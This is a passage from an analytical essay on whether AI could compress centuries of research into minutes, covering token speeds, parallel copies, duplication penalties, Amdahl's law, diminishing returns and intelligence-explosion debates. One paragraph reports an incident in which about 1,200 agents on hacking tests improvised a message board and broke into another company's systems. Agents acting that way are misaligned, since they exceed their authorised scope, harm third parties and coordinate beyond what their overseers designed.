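| 50 (leading models in ordinary service) | 2 hours 47 minutes | 3 | 7.9 years | 9.5 months to 79 years |
| 1,000 (Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips, roughly) | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 58 | 4.8 months | 2 weeks to 4 years |
| 17,000 (Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip) | 29 seconds | 980 | 8.5 days | 20 hours to 12 weeks |
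| 42 million (no existing system) | 0.01 seconds | 2.4 million | 5 minutes | 30 seconds to 50 minutes |

These calendar times are shorter than the formula for subjective time would give, because a researcher works only 200,000 hours in a century, less than a quarter of the total, while the machine also runs through nights and weekends. At a speedup of 58, a hundred full years take 21 months.

The range matters most in the first row. If a researcher-day takes 50,000 tokens, leading models in ordinary service already think about 29 times as fast as people. If it takes five million, they think at less than a third of human speed. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the models most people use think faster than a human researcher. At 1,000 tokens a second, a model would be faster across the whole range, by a factor of 6 to 580. The third row is hypothetical, because Llama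 3.1 8B could not do a researcher's work in any number of tokens.

None of these systems is close to thinking for "centuries in minutes". A century in five minutes requires about 42 million tokens a second, which is over 40,000 times the speed of Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips and about 2,500 times that of the Taalas chip. If each chip generation were 25% faster than the last, reaching that speed from 1,000 tokens a second would take 48 generations. A different kind of chip can gain more than 25% in one step, as Cerebras's sevenfold lead shows, but 42 million tokens a second leaves only 24 nanoseconds per token. The fastest single matrix multiplication on an A100 takes nearly 200 times as long, and a large model needs hundreds of them in a row for each token.

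Even the idealised circuit from the discussion of Erdil's essay, at about 21 microseconds per token, would be almost 900 times too slow, though it would still get through the century in three days. So if the other premises hold, a mind that reasons token by token doesn't need impossible hardware for a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. For a takeoff that lasts minutes, it would need either a radically different design or far fewer tokens for the same work.

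### What the conversion leaves out

The estimate of 500,000 tokens counts what models wrote during a working day, but they weren't writing the whole time. If the runs lasted the full eight hours, the models averaged only 17 tokens a second, well below the rate at which current models can write. They presumably spent much of the remaining time waiting for programs to run, and faster token generation doesn't shorten that wait. Suppose that a researcher-day's worth of work includes one hour of waiting for tools. At 1,000 tokens a second, the writing takes just over eight minutes and the whole job takes 68, so the speedup over an eight-hour day is 7 instead of 58. With infinitely fast writing, it would be 8.

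Published figures for the time per task often omit this waiting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists an average of 19.2 minutes per task at the model's highest setting. The firm calculates these figures by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed, as its *Comparison of Models* explains, so they cover only the model's own work. At 71 tokens a second, the model writes about 80,000 tokens per task. Even on a simple request, it takes more than three and a half minutes to begin its answer, because it reasons first.

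Reading and reasoning account for most of the time on fast hardware as well. In VentureBeat's example, Kimi K2.6 answered a programming request in 500 tokens, which take about half a second to generate at 981 tokens a second. The whole response took 5.6 seconds because the system first processed a 10,000-token prompt and reasoned about it. The same request took 163.7 seconds on Moonshot AI's own service, so the faster hardware still cut the total time by a factor of 29.

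The speedup also depends on how many tokens each task takes, and that number can change. Using a tenth as many tokens would help as much as a chip ten times as fast. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests shortening the reasoning and giving models a larger vocabulary, so that each token carries more information. Some savings of this kind are already visible. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed more of the tasks. OpenAI also improved the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the new model and harness together made the system 1.9 times as fast on a test of web browsing. However, a model that follows a wrong idea for 100,000 tokens uses up a fifth of a researcher-day and may produce nothing useful.

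The benchmark figure's most serious omission is the work that models can't do. It counts the tokens the models wrote, not whether they achieved what a skilled person would have in the same eight hours. Chan and colleagues themselves note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, so the model has no speedup on those tasks. Running it at 1,000 tokens a second instead of 50 would let it make twenty attempts in the time of one, which helps if it fails by bad luck, but not if it lacks an ability that the task requires.

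## Many copies at once and the limits of working in parallel

No existing system can do a century's worth of thinking in minutes on its own, but AI companies run many copies of their models at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the capacity for about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of a researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, that capacity equals the output of 20 million researchers. Because the number of tokens in a day's work is so uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from two million to 200 million.

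The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts all of the company's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. But even a small fraction of 20 million would be an enormous expansion, since the leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

At 250 working days a year, 20 million researcher-days make 80,000 researcher-years, or about 56 for every minute of the day. At that rate, a hundred researcher-years would take 1.8 minutes, and three hundred would take 5.4. If an AI could do the work, existing hardware would be enough to achieve "centuries in minutes", measured by the total amount of work, without a ten-million-fold speedup. A million researcher-years, the total for 10,000 researchers over a century, would take twelve and a half days.

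But each copy does very little in that time. At 50 tokens a second, it takes about 2.3 million copies to write 10 trillion tokens a day. In 1.8 minutes each copy writes 5,400 tokens, about five minutes' work for a human researcher. This "century" is equivalent to 2.3 million researchers thinking for five minutes each. Together they could check a very long list of separate possibilities, but none could finish a task that takes a human researcher an afternoon.

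### The duplication penalty

Economists who model research have a standard way to describe what extra researchers add:

pace of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the *duplication penalty*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because researchers working at the same time partly repeat one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The penalty grows as λ falls below 1. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as the workforce grows.

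| λ | Twice as many researchers | 100 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 25 | 630 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 | 16 |

A company that went from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 20 million would be in the last column. Its progress would speed up by a factor of 10,000 or 16, depending on λ.

Faster thinking carries no such penalty. If everyone on a team thinks 100 times faster, their discussions and their progress also go 100 times faster, as long as the work consists only of thinking. To get the same result from extra copies at a λ of 0.5, the company would need 10,000 times as many researchers. The speed-of-thought argument is therefore weaker when copies replace speed, even if the total amount of thinking stays the same.

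Nobody knows λ with confidence. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, with no penalty for working in parallel. But the underlying data measure the workforce by the number of people publishing papers, and the data come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress credited to additional researchers may be due to additional chips.

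*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a low λ is hard to tell apart from β, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, because in both cases more researchers bring less progress than expected. It also suggests that λ could fall as an AI workforce grows, because the copies would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide. If so, an estimate of λ from a field with thousands of researchers would be too high for one with millions.

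The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The copying premise therefore requires a system that can already do the hardest parts of the work, since adding copies can't make up for an ability they all lack.

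### The 330,000 copies of *AI 2027*

A dispute over *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from 2025, shows how much depends on the penalty for working in parallel. In the scenario, a company in October 2027 runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. In one month they do 330,000 × 57 ÷ 12, or about 1.6 million, person-years of work. A team of 100 people would need almost 16,000 years to do the same amount.

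In an online discussion, a critic asked why inventing superintelligence should take so much work. One of the forecasters replied that the total depends on the penalty for working in parallel. The 330,000 copies are equivalent to 3,300 teams of 100. Without a penalty, they would be equivalent to one such team running 3,300 times faster, on top of the 57-fold speedup. If the extra copies gave only a 50-fold speedup, the month would amount to roughly 250 years of one team's work (50 × 57 ÷ 12). The forecaster put the range at 250 to 25,000 subjective years, though the same calculation without a penalty gives only about 16,000.

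The factor of 50 was an illustration, not a measurement. It corresponds to a λ of about 0.48, since 3,300 to the power of 0.48 is about 50. Lowering λ from 1 to this value removes more than 98% of the month's progress. The remaining progress is still large. With the same λ, a laboratory of 2,000 human researchers would need about 56 years to match it, assuming their work consisted only of thinking.

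At 57 times human speed, each copy has 4.75 subjective years in October, so a problem that needs ten years of sequential thought would still be unfinished at the end of the month, however many copies the company ran.

### Trammell's ceiling

With any λ above zero, the standard formula implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even within the next ten minutes. Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. His argument starts from the difference between goods and ideas. A factory owner who doubles all the labour, machines and materials can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but doubling everything that goes into research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because a second copy of the same blueprint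 is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots at a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, extra engineers would have nothing useful to do.

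He uses the term *parallelization technology* for the simulator and other tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. One of his examples is the software Anthropic has developed for running teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. If λ is 0.5 and a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, the formula predicts progress 100 times as fast. But if the company's tools can occupy only 200,000 researchers at once, the other 19.8 million add nothing, and progress is only ten times as fast.

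Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the supply of researchers, so earlier models could ignore it. Automated research could change that by increasing the supply very quickly. An intelligence explosion then depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard models are right.
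- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Historical data can't show which case applies, because the ceiling has hardly ever been the limit. But the data can still rule out an explosion, because the feedback loop would fade in this model too if the quality of AI algorithms had grown more slowly than the research effort behind it.

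Trammell argues that researchers can't avoid the problem by using more chips to run every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the structure needed to store them. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and their choices depend on what they have already learned.

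He identifies two sources of delay in realistic AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments, since a training run consists partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find. Learning how to coordinate more of them is itself a research problem, with its own limits on parallel work.

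Trammell argues that forecasts leave out a quantity that hardly anyone has studied. He doesn't conclude that the limits of working in parallel will prevent or even delay an explosion. Automation could also speed up research by making each AI more capable, which needs no extra copies.

### Measuring the returns to more agents

To measure λ, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the effect of λ from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

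NanoGPT is a convenient subject because programmers already compete to train it quickly. METR (2026) describes the contest, in which entrants try to reach a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. As of April 2026, the public record of improvements included four by AI agents. An easier test would use that record to check whether the past improvements work independently of each other. If they do, different people could have found them all at once, but if each one works only on top of those before it, they probably had to come in order.

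Several groups have run similar experiments on a much smaller scale, some before Trammell made his proposal. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports on agents that entered 30 past machine-learning competitions, each agent with its own chip. After 24 hours, one agent beat 56.8% of the human competitors on average, four beat 71.2%, and eight beat 71.8%. Going from four agents to eight therefore added almost nothing. This may be partly because each further place in a ranking is harder to gain, which is the kind of confusion he wants to avoid.

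Another comparison from the same experiment avoids that problem. Eight agents that shared nothing did well in the first hours but then stopped improving. After 72 hours they had reached 65.2%, about the same as a single agent at 63.5%. Eight agents that could build on each other's solutions reached 76.0%. Both groups of eight used the same chips, so nearly all of the lasting benefit of running eight agents instead of one came from sharing.

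*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four independent agents on the same total budget. One of the four tasks was improving the training of a small language model, which is close to the NanoGPT proposal. The four agents did no better than the single agent on this task, but 10 to 21% better on the other three. Even on the language model task, they presumably finished sooner, because each had only a quarter of the budget. But in all these setups, the agents stalled long before the money ran out, making smaller and smaller changes as their records of past attempts grew.

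The remedy was a simple way to coordinate four agents. They could see one another's solutions, and three times during the run the software erased all their records and restarted them from the best solution so far. This team did best on all four tasks, including training the language model. It is a small example of parallelization technology raising the limit on what agents can achieve in parallel, though the gain shrank after each restart.

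Delegation helps less in ordinary programming. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested agents that could hand parts of a project to helpers, usually seven to ten. Scores rose by 1.2 to 4.7 points across three generations of models, at roughly three times the cost. At equal cost, the agents with helpers scored no higher than an agent working alone, and they mostly took about as long.

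None of these experiments used more than about ten agents on a problem, so they provide little evidence about how millions would perform. They do show that the gains from working in parallel can be small when agents coordinate poorly.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Some work can't be divided at all, however good the tools. *Amdahl's law*, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the greatest possible gain:

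speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Here p is the share of the job that can be divided and n is the number of workers. If 95% of the job can be divided, no number of workers makes it more than 20 times faster, and if only half can be divided, the limit is twice as fast.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of one to five agents and sets of 20 programming tasks. When 18 of the tasks were independent, larger teams finished sooner, though not by as much as the law allows. Adding agents saved almost no time when 16 of the tasks depended on one another.

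Dividing work among several agents can make the results worse when each step depends on earlier ones. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures on equal budgets. The best teams beat a single agent by 81% on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions. On a planning game in which each move limits the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. The teams had to spend part of their fixed budget on messages, which never contained everything the sender knew.

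Under Amdahl's law, copies that think at human speed could achieve "centuries in minutes" only if almost none of the research had to be done in sequence. For a century of research to fit into five minutes, the longest chain of dependent steps could take no more than five minutes of thought, about one part in ten million of the century. Faster thinking raises this limit in direct proportion. The chain could contain almost five hours of human-speed thought at a speedup of 58, and five weeks at 10,000.

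The length of the chain depends on how discoveries build on each other. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that insights are serial, since each breakthrough requires someone to have understood the last. On this view, extra agents can take over the routine work between breakthroughs but can't shorten the sequence. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is serial insight, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold. A century of biology would then take at least ten years, the slow end of the five to ten that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted.

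Liang applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. More copies would not produce new architectures sooner, but an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of serial thinking in a few days. This objection to copying therefore supports the claim that speed matters. It also suggests that a takeoff could be fast in calendar time but slow in the AI's subjective time.

The evidence for the claim is thin. The split between 90% and 10% is an assumption, and the formal model describes people who direct AI systems, not AI systems that do research alone. Liang excludes AI with its own goals from the model and identifies learning during a task as the most likely way for the model to fail. The model also doesn't establish that insight is serial, which is a premise about how discovery works. Even if insight is serial within one line of research, separate lines can advance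 at the same time, so the total number of breakthroughs matters less than the longest sequence of them.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter version of this idea from computer science. It distinguishes "wide" problems from "deep" ones, using Sudoku as an example. An easy puzzle is wide because many blanks can be filled in independently, so a group of people could divide them up. In a hard puzzle, which is deep, each blank depends on others, and the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. Adding people speeds up only the easy puzzle, even if both take the same total effort.

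Formally, a problem counts as parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's length. For an input of a million symbols, that might mean 20 steps, or 400, instead of a million. Any other problem is *inherently serial*. A standard example is working out the output of a large network of logic gates, where each gate is trivial but its result depends on the gates before it. Predicting the exact motion of many colliding balls is just as hard, because the balls can be arranged to act as a computer. Both problems are inherently serial only if some problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently have no fast parallel solution, which is widely believed but unproved.

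Liu and colleagues also cite evidence from language models. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Voting is a crude way to combine copies, though, because the chains can't build on each other.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. A problem that is serial in general may have a parallel shortcut in most of the cases people care about, and an approximate answer may be good enough. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without computing the path of every molecule. So the theory shows that some thinking can't be split among many copies, but not how much of research is like that.

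### Do copies coordinate better than people?

A defender of the copying premise can reply that the penalties known from human research reflect human weaknesses. A new employee needs months to learn what colleagues know, and much of it never gets written down. A new copy of an AI starts with the same weights as the others, can start with the same context, and can immediately read their code and experiment logs. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But he answers that "a large jump is not the same as an infinite ceiling", so a workforce that keeps growing could still reach the limit later.

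There is already some evidence for the jump. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and took on specialised roles wrote programs for AI chips that ran with 1.9 to 27.5% less delay than those of independent agents. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents trying to improve the training of a small language model, which organised themselves into teams for architecture, training schedule and optimiser and found seven improvements of quite different kinds. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents that each controlled a real robot copied successful training methods from one another, and the time needed to find a reliable method fell sharply as the researchers added more agent-robot pairs.

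An incident at OpenAI in 2026 involved far more agents than any of these experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the company had set about 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests, each in isolation. Although nobody had designed a way for them to cooperate, the agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. However, breaking into a computer system suits many agents working in parallel, because they can all look for an opening and one success is enough for all of them.

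Copies with identical weights start with the same knowledge, but they have to send each other anything they discover afterwards. At 10 trillion tokens a day, the copies would together write 116 million tokens a second. If each passed on a thousandth of what it wrote, the others would still receive about a novel's worth of new text every second. Models can read much faster than they write, but each copy would have to ignore most of it, and something would have to decide which parts each one needed. The hierarchy that Good imagined in 1962 is one solution, but it brings back some of the filtering and delay that slow down large human organisations.

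Agents with the same model, software and context also tend to have the same ideas, so a thousand of them may explore few more ideas than ten would. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of agents that spent days improving one model and converged on a single body of training data, although they were free to explore others. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of today's systems but expects it to ease, because developers can alter a neural network far more than anyone can alter a brain, and could eventually build teams of AIs that differ from one another more than people do.

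## Whether more thinking gives proportionally more progress

Faster minds and extra copies both increase the amount of thinking. The speed-of-thought argument works only if progress increases in proportion, so that a thousand times as much thinking brings a thousand times as much progress. This can fail because the thinker isn't capable of the ideas a problem needs, or because each advance leaves harder problems to solve.

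### Speed and quality of thought

Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind faster would lead to any human insight, though he added that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the mind first. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so it doesn't help with anything the mind can't do at all.

Time can make up for a lack of talent if a mind has at least a little ability. Suppose a gifted researcher has a one in ten chance of finding the right idea on any given day, and an ordinary researcher has a one in 10,000 chance. On average, the gifted researcher needs ten days and the ordinary one needs 27 years. A machine that thinks like the ordinary researcher, but 1,000 times faster, also needs ten days.

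This calculation assumes that every day brings a fresh attempt and that the machine recognises the right idea when it finds it. A mathematician can check a proof, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one. A thinker who misses an idea because of a fixed habit of thought will keep missing it, however many days pass. People can sometimes break such habits by studying and by writing down what worked, so a person with a thousand years to think would probably end up a better thinker. A machine that can't learn from its own work would be more like the dog, because it wouldn't improve in this way.

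A 1999 chess game shows how much the quality of thinking can matter. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky uses the game as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently, since speech carries so little information between brains. Copies of an AI could share far more, but even perfect sharing wouldn't give them a move that none of them could find.

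### How much harder ideas become

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That growth rate stayed roughly constant for decades, but sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher adds about an eighteenth as much to it.

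The *depletion of easy ideas*, or β (beta), measures this decline. It enters the formula for research growth alongside λ, the penalty for working in parallel:

growth rate ∝ (number of researchers)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

With λ set to 1, the chip figures imply that β is about 0.19. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, a three-million-fold increase. To keep the growth rate constant, the number of researchers had to rise in proportion to the level of technology raised to the power of β. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, and 18 is about three million to the power of 0.19. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more research than the one before.

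If the industry had suddenly multiplied its research effort by 100 and kept it there, the first doubling would have taken a week instead of two years. Each later doubling would have taken 14% longer than the one before.

| Time since the increase | Doublings with the original effort | Doublings with 100 times the effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 16 | 30 |
| 10 years | 4 | 32 | 8 |
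| 100 years | 16 | 49 | 3 |

These figures only illustrate the formula, because 49 more doublings would require transistors much smaller than atoms. The figures show that a hundred times the effort gives a hundred times the gain only at the very beginning.

They also show that one year of the larger effort achieves the same 16 doublings as a century of the original effort. If everyone in a field thinks 100 times faster, and the work consists only of thinking, they do a century's research in a year, however hard new ideas have become to find. Depletion therefore doesn't refute the claim of "centuries in minutes", but it does mean that those centuries bring less progress. The historical pace, which the industry sustained by adding researchers, would bring 50 doublings in a century. A fixed workforce thinking 100 times faster would achieve less than a third as many in a year.

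The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He thinks that alone could be dangerously fast.

Chips are an unusually favourable case. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3, so each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times as much research as the one before. A hundredfold increase in research effort would produce only slightly more than two doublings before growth fell back to its original rate.

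However, β depends on how one measures progress. The study compares the number of researchers with *percentage* growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by that measure, but asks why it should be the benchmark. In absolute terms, the industry added about three million times as many transistors to each chip per year in 2014 as in 1971. It had 18 times as many researchers, so by this measure each was some 165,000 times as productive. Even with percentage growth, β would double to about 0.39 if engineers tracked the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit on a chip, because halving the width quadruples the number.

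### Exponential effort and linear progress

Some critics go further and argue that progress is only linear even when the effort behind it grows exponentially. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the programming library Keras, supported this with a small simulation in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random amount of effort required. Researchers with equal amounts of effort to give arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can make with that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. In this model, a field needs more and more researchers to keep a steady pace.

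Chollet then applied the idea to an AI that improves itself. Every discovery makes the AI faster, but each is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so the AI's total gain approaches a ceiling and its progress slows towards zero. This result depends on the pool of discoveries being finite. He acknowledged that with an unlimited pool, progress would be proportional to effort, and that with a large enough one, it could be exponential for a while. That initial period would be enough for a takeoff if it lasted long enough to carry AI far beyond human level.

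In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued more broadly that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. As evidence, he pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have proportionally exceptional achievements. He wrote that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", because most of our problem-solving ability lies in our shared tools and knowledge.

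Yudkowsky replied that we can learn little about minds outside the human range from the achievements of gifted people, since Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. In MIRI's reply to the claim about bottlenecks, he considered a case where AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that AI progress might be only 50 times as fast, which would still be a large speedup.

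At the guessed 50 times the normal pace, a century of AI research would take two years. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, not a fast one, unless the researchers' improvements sped them up further. Much of the loss in Yudkowsky's example comes from waiting for experiments, though, so it would remain even if every extra hour of thought were as useful as the last.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022, since published in *Philosophical Studies*), David Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level but disputes that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Some of his objections concern energy, factories and other physical limits, and the others concern the returns to thinking.

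Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad concedes that human research slows down partly because people struggle to handle a large body of existing knowledge, and that AI would be better at this. But he argues that easy problems run out no matter who does the research, and that even a mild decline in returns becomes severe over many rounds of improvement.

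Improvements also accumulate over many rounds. In the chip industry, effort increased 18-fold while the number of transistors increased three-million-fold. If AI researchers' productivity rose in proportion to such gains, they would easily keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Whether real AI research works this way depends on how λ compares with β in that field.

Thorstad also examines arguments for rapid growth, including Chalmers's proposal that any increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with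 skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ resistance to improvement

To get explosive growth, Bostrom supposes that resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance, falls as a system improves. He bases this on the assumption that computing capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. He is right, but this weakens Bostrom's claim only slightly. On Bostrom's assumption, a system twice as capable has half the resistance to a further unit of improvement. With the extra researchers included, it has about 57% of the resistance, so improvement still gets easier in Bostrom's sense.

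The correction would matter far more if intelligence grew much more slowly than computing capacity, as Thorstad argues it does. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He asks defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially.

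### What a chess rating measures

Computer chess is the most familiar of these examples. The computer scientist Edward Felten (2018), writing on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, presented a graph of the strength of chess programs since the 1980s. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power grew by about 60% a year and the programs' algorithms also improved exponentially.

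Felten asked what would happen if designing intelligent machines were like chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its performance as a designer. The machine's rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Over a time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T × log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth and far from an explosion. Felten's idea is similar to Vinge's half-joking law about software, and it has supporting evidence from one domain, chess.

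Ord replies that the straight line is a product of the scale. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which he calls strength. One player's odds of beating another are simply the ratio of their strengths:

difference in rating = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of strengths)

A lead of 100 rating points in chess means odds of 1.8 to 1, which is the 64% chance of winning that Felten gives. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. So when ratings rise in a straight line, strength, measured by these odds, grows exponentially. Ord thinks it is unclear which of the two better describes progress in chess.

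Even on the more generous scale, the figures for chess don't support the premise that a thousand times the thinking gives a thousand times the result. Suppose programs gained 1,200 points in 30 years, which is a thousandfold increase in strength on that scale. At 60% a year, computing power grew about 1.3-million-fold over the same period. Strength would then have risen roughly as the square root of computing power, so a thousandfold increase in computing power would have made the programs about 32 times as strong. The returns would be lower still if part of the gain came from better algorithms.

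Strength meets Thorstad's request for a measure that grows exponentially, but he could ask why better odds in a game should translate into better research. The right scale for the speed-of-thought argument would measure how quickly a system can produce the next useful discovery, which neither ratings nor odds measure.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

Felten connects the chess result to computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. He finds it plausible that designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess, though he says nobody can know for sure. Keith Adams makes a version of this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He objects that fears about superintelligence rest on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, whereas complexity theory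 gives a technical account of what makes a problem hard.

For some problems, the best known methods take twice as long with each item added. A computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time, since doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024. A computer a million times as fast can handle about 20 more than the original. If research mostly consisted of such problems, a mind with an enormous speedup would hardly get further than a human. For many other problems, the work grows much more slowly. Where it grows with the cube of the problem's size, a thousandfold speedup lets a computer solve problems ten times as large in the same time.

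Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the argument from complexity needs many questionable premises. Complexity results usually concern worst cases and exact answers, while useful work seldom requires either. For example, finding the shortest route through thousands of addresses can be extremely hard, but a delivery company can use a route a few per cent longer, which ordinary software finds quickly. The argument also leaves out that an AI can be given more resources, and that better programming can bring large savings without changing how the work grows with the problem's size.

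He also objects that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects. A player who is only somewhat better than the opponent will win most of their games. This matters for an AI in conflict with people, but less for the claim about centuries of science, because discoveries don't get easier when the rival researchers are slower.

Complexity does limit some real tasks, such as predicting chaotic systems. Small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially, so each additional day of useful forecasting requires the starting measurements to be more accurate by a constant factor. This linear return on exponential effort comes from the atmosphere itself, so a cleverer forecaster can't remove it. Nobody has shown that AI research, in which researchers can use approximate answers and change their methods, is a problem of this kind.

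### What extra time buys

A more direct test is to give a system more time and measure how much its work improves. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

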